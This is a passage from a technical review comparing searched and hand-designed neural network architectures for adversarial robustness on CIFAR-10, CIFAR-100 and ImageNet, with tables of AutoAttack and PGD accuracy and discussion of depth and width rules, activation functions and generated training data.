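Their hand-designed baselines look too weak. They list 37.7 million operations for ResNet-18, which fits the ImageNet version. That version shrinks a 32-by-32 image to 8 by 8 before the first block. The usual CIFAR-10 version keeps the image at full size at first and needs about 560 million operations, roughly as many as DARTS. If they tested the ImageNet version, its 43.2% accuracy under AutoAttack understates how robust a ResNet can be. Peng and colleagues report 50.0% for a ResNet-50 after plain adversarial training, more than any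 searched network in the table except NADAR and ARNAS, though the ResNet-50 has 26 million parameters.

Huang and colleagues ran the fairest direct comparison. They enlarged AdvRush and RACL by changing the number of cells and channels until both needed about as much computation as WRN-28-10, a wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the basic width. They then trained every network with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against consistent predictions on attacked ones, and scored each by its accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

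| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 5.20 | 51.66% | 25.26% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.3 | 5.10 | 47.48% | 23.69% |
| RACL | 32.5 | 4.93 | 51.37% | 25.65% |
| AdvRush | 32.6 | 4.97 | 52.90% | 25.27% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 | 5.11 | 54.42% | 26.75% |

RobNet-large-v2 trails the ordinary wide ResNet by four points, although Guo and colleagues reported that it led by more than three under PGD. RACL roughly ties with the wide ResNet. AdvRush leads the wide ResNet by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. The best network is RobustResNet-A1, which Huang and colleagues designed without NAS. It has about half the parameters of the wide ResNet.

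This test may put the searched cells at a disadvantage. The original AdvRush has about 4 million parameters, and a cell chosen for a network that small may not suit one eight times as large. The comparison also leaves out RobNet-free, the strongest RobNet, and ARNAS, which came later. In their appendix, Huang and colleagues claim a lead of at least 2.5 points over searched networks, but their table shows a lead of 1.5 points over AdvRush.

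### Rules for depth and width

RobustResNet-A1 builds on research into how to distribute a network's layers and channels, a choice that most robust searches leave fixed. A wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 has three stages, each working on smaller feature maps than the one before. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tried different widths for each stage of WRN-34-10. Narrowing the last stage improved robustness unless it removed too many filters, while narrowing either of the first two stages usually reduced robustness.

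In the retest by Huang and colleagues, the 2021 study's redesigned network, WRN-34-R, scored 53.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 52.0% for a standard wide ResNet of the same size, but it needed twice the computation. Against a standard network with nearly equal computation, its lead was 0.6 points. ARNAS gained most from a similar change, a 1-2-2 channel ratio that also makes the last stage narrower than usual. Ou and colleagues cite the 2021 study as their motivation, so people had found the main idea behind that gain before the search began.

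Huang and colleagues then trained all 343 combinations of seven depths across three stages, and all 512 combinations of eight widths. Adding layers or channels did not reliably make a network more robust. Their distribution did matter, and the best networks again had a small last stage. For a fixed amount of computation, robustness was highest when

$$\frac{\sum_i D_i}{\sum_i D_i + \sum_i W_i} \approx 0.7,$$

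where $D_i$ is the number of blocks in stage $i$ and $W_i$ is its widening factor. A standard WRN-28-10 has four blocks and a factor of 10 in each stage, so its value is 12/(12 + 30) ≈ 0.29. By this rule, it is much too wide and shallow.

Peng and colleagues looked for a rule that also works for the four-stage networks common on ImageNet. They trained networks with random combinations of depth and width and found that the most robust had an average ratio of channels to blocks between 7.5 and 13.5, excluding the last stage. The first three stages of ResNet-50 have 64, 128 and 256 channels and 3, 4 and 6 blocks, so their ratios are 21, 32 and 43, averaging 32. The redesigned version has 36, 72 and 140 channels and 5, 8 and 13 blocks, with an average ratio of 9. This change alone raised accuracy under ten-step PGD on ImageNet from 30.6% to 33.9%, with almost the same number of parameters.

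The preference for deep, narrow networks fits the finding that deeper DARTS cells are harder to attack, though those cells had only standard training.

These "hand-designed" networks also came from an extensive search. Huang and colleagues adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks, far more than most robust searches do. They searched over depth and width and turned the results into a rule, while NAS papers usually search over connections inside a cell and return one network.

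Rules like these can also fail when combined. *RobArch* (2023), an earlier paper by the team behind *Robust Principles*, found good values for three settings that control width, but a network with all three was less robust. This is the best argument for automated search in this area, because separate improvements may not add up and a search can test them together.

### Blocks and activation functions

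Huang and colleagues also changed the blocks of a large wide ResNet while keeping its size and computation nearly constant. Its accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 56.8% to 60.5%. More than half of the gain came from hierarchical convolutions, which split the channels into groups and pass each group's result to the next.

The effect of squeeze-and-excitation blocks on robustness, which varied across earlier studies, depends partly on how strongly the blocks compress the channels. In tests by Peng and colleagues on CIFAR-10, compression by a factor of 2 to 16 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.5 to 0.8 points, while a factor of 64 lowered it by 0.9. This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because Huang and colleagues measured a small loss at a factor of 16, which became a small gain when they added a skip connection around the block.

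Replacing one fixed activation function with another is a cleaner test of design because it leaves the weights and connections unchanged. Peng and colleagues replaced ReLU with SiLU, a smooth version of it, in ResNet-50 and gained 3.5 points of accuracy under PGD on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues found that smooth functions usually did not help with ordinary adversarial training on smaller images, but did help when the training recipe was longer and more advanced.

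The 2026 experiments by Yu and colleagues, which found the best robustness at a maximum second derivative between 4 and 10, suggest that both functions are poor choices. They tested three families of smooth functions, and the curves nearly coincided when plotted against this measure of sharpness, at least for values below 15. One of the families is

$$\frac{x}{1 + e^{-\alpha x}},$$

with a maximum second derivative of $\alpha/2$. SiLU is the case $\alpha = 1$, so its value is 0.5, far below the best range. As $\alpha$ grows, the function approaches ReLU, which has a sharp corner. The best choice would be between the two, with $\alpha$ from about 8 to 20. Trying such a function in the redesigned networks would show whether the gains add up.

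### What the leading networks have in common

RobustBench is a public ranking of robust image classifiers. In April 2026, its top five networks for CIFAR-10 at an attack budget of 8/255 were all wide ResNets or modified versions of them, and none came from NAS. The leader, WRN-94-16, had 93.7% accuracy on clean images and 73.7% under attack. The redesigned WRN-70-16 by Peng and colleagues was fourth with 71.07% under attack, just ahead of the standard WRN-70-16 with 70.69%. A standard WRN-70-16 led the CIFAR-100 ranking with 42.7%.

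The second-placed CIFAR-10 entry shows that even AutoAttack can be too weak. It is the leading network with an added operation, MeanSparse, that suppresses small variations in the features. Its robust accuracy was 75.3% under AutoAttack, enough for first place, but fell to 73.1% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy likewise fell from 44.8% to 42.3%. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the ranking, invites such adapted attacks to keep new defences from being overfitted to AutoAttack, but few robust searches have been tested with one.

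Most of the top entries were trained on generated images. The third used 300 million, and the fourth and fifth used 50 million. Figures from Peng and colleagues make it possible to compare the effect of generated data with the effects of architecture, size and training method. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. MART is a form of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images.

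| Training | WRN-28-10 | Redesigned WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 | Redesigned WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.45% | 51.96% | 50.19% | 52.13% |
| TRADES | 51.79% | 52.10% | not reported | not reported |
| MART | 50.30% | 50.81% | not reported | not reported |
| 1 million generated images | 61.66% | 65.11% | 65.02% | 66.33% |
| 50 million generated images | not reported | not reported | 70.69% | 71.07% |

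Generated images make by far the largest difference. Training with one million of them adds 13 to 15 points compared with plain adversarial training, although that recipe also trains for longer. Going from one million to 50 million adds almost 6 more points to the standard WRN-70-16. Making the standard network seven times as large adds 1.7 points with plain adversarial training and 3.4 with one million generated images. Switching from plain adversarial training to TRADES adds 3.3 points.

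The benefit of the redesign ranges from 0.3 to 3.5 points. For WRN-28-10 it nearly disappears with TRADES or MART, so much of the gain under plain training may arise because the redesign compensates for a weak training method. RobustResNet-A1's lead over WRN-28-10 under PGD also shrinks, from 5.2 points after plain training to 2.8 after TRADES and 1.7 after MART. For the largest network trained on 50 million images, the redesign adds 0.38 points, or 38 test images out of 10,000.

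Design can still save a lot of computation. With a million generated images, the redesigned WRN-28-10 matches the standard WRN-70-16 with about a seventh of its parameters. Huang and colleagues matched the roughly 60% of a standard WRN-70-16 trained without extra data, using 39 million parameters instead of 267 million.

Peng and colleagues say their networks are more robust than all the searched ones they compared, but in that comparison only their own networks were trained on generated images. When both were trained with TRADES, their redesigned WRN-28-10 reached 52.10% and an enlarged AdvRush network reached 52.08%. Huang and colleagues report 52.90% for the same AdvRush network, so networks built from a good searched cell can be about as robust as those built with some of the best hand-designed rules.

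### From small images to ImageNet

The redesign by Peng and colleagues works better on ImageNet than on CIFAR. At a budget of 4/255, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.0% to 44.1%, and a larger wide ResNet's from 42.0% to 48.9%. The team chose its design rules on ImageNet, which may be why the gains are largest there. Researchers who search for robust architectures usually do the reverse, choosing a cell on CIFAR-10 and hoping that it transfers.

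DSRNA's lead on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to ImageNet, even in its own reported results. On CIFAR-10, Hosseini and colleagues reported that the certified-bound version of DSRNA scored three points higher under PGD than a version of PC-DARTS that attacks the architecture scores during the search. On ImageNet, DSRNA was 1.2 points behind it. Both networks scored about 76% on clean ImageNet images and 45% to 47% under 100-step PGD. These scores are hard to believe if the budget was 8/255, as on CIFAR-10, because the best redesigned network in *Robust Principles* kept only 25.3% at that budget, even with over 100 million parameters.

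When Peng and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with the same fast recipe, those derived from architecture search were neither especially robust nor especially vulnerable. Under ten-step PGD at 4/255, EfficientNet-B5 kept 33.3% accuracy, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-50 and 35.4% for DenseNet-161. All three have between 26 and 30 million parameters.

Ou and colleagues claim that ARNAS stays robust on harder tasks, based on its 50.0% accuracy under FGSM on Tiny-ImageNet, which is 92% of its clean accuracy. ABanditNAS kept a similar 90% of its clean accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10, but AutoAttack later showed that this result overstated its robustness. ARNAS kept only 73% under FGSM on CIFAR-10. The Tiny-ImageNet network may therefore have masked gradients, and AutoAttack could lower its accuracy well below the 21.5% it reached under PGD.

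On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, ARNAS reached 92.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 89.6% for P-DARTS. PGD lowered ARNAS's accuracy by only 4 points, compared with 30 on CIFAR-10, so this result also needs checking with AutoAttack. The only credible support for ARNAS's advantage beyond CIFAR-10 is therefore its 3.7-point lead over P-DARTS under PGD on CIFAR-100.

### Other attacks and other kinds of network

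Ou and colleagues also tested ARNAS on adversarial examples made on other networks. They argue that its good results rule out masked gradients, because such attacks don't use the target's gradient. But on examples made on WRN-34-R, ABanditNAS kept 69.6% accuracy, compared with 70.0% for ARNAS and 69.0% for AdvRush. Under AutoAttack, ABanditNAS has only 16% accuracy and ARNAS has 53%, so good results on transferred examples are weak evidence of robustness. The AutoAttack score is better evidence for ARNAS on CIFAR-10, since AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

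A network with a good AutoAttack score at 8/255 may still not resist other kinds of perturbation. NERO-Net was less robust than NSGA-Net under the usual budget but more robust under an L2 budget, so the choice of budget can change which architecture looks better.

The evidence on vision transformers comes from hand-designed networks. On ImageNet, the redesigned ResNet-50 beat XCiT-S12, a transformer of the same size, by 44.1% to 41.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. The lead was 1.3 points for networks with 104 million parameters. Peng and colleagues took the transformer scores from other papers, whose training recipes include extra steps for transformers. Using the same recipe for both would not have made the comparison fairer, because Swin-T, another transformer, reached only 38.8% clean accuracy with the fast recipe they used for convolutional networks.

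G-RNA is a robust search method for graph neural networks, which process data such as social networks or citations. Attackers of these models usually add or remove connections in the graph instead of changing colour values in an image, so the AutoAttack scores of image classifiers don't measure how well such a search works.
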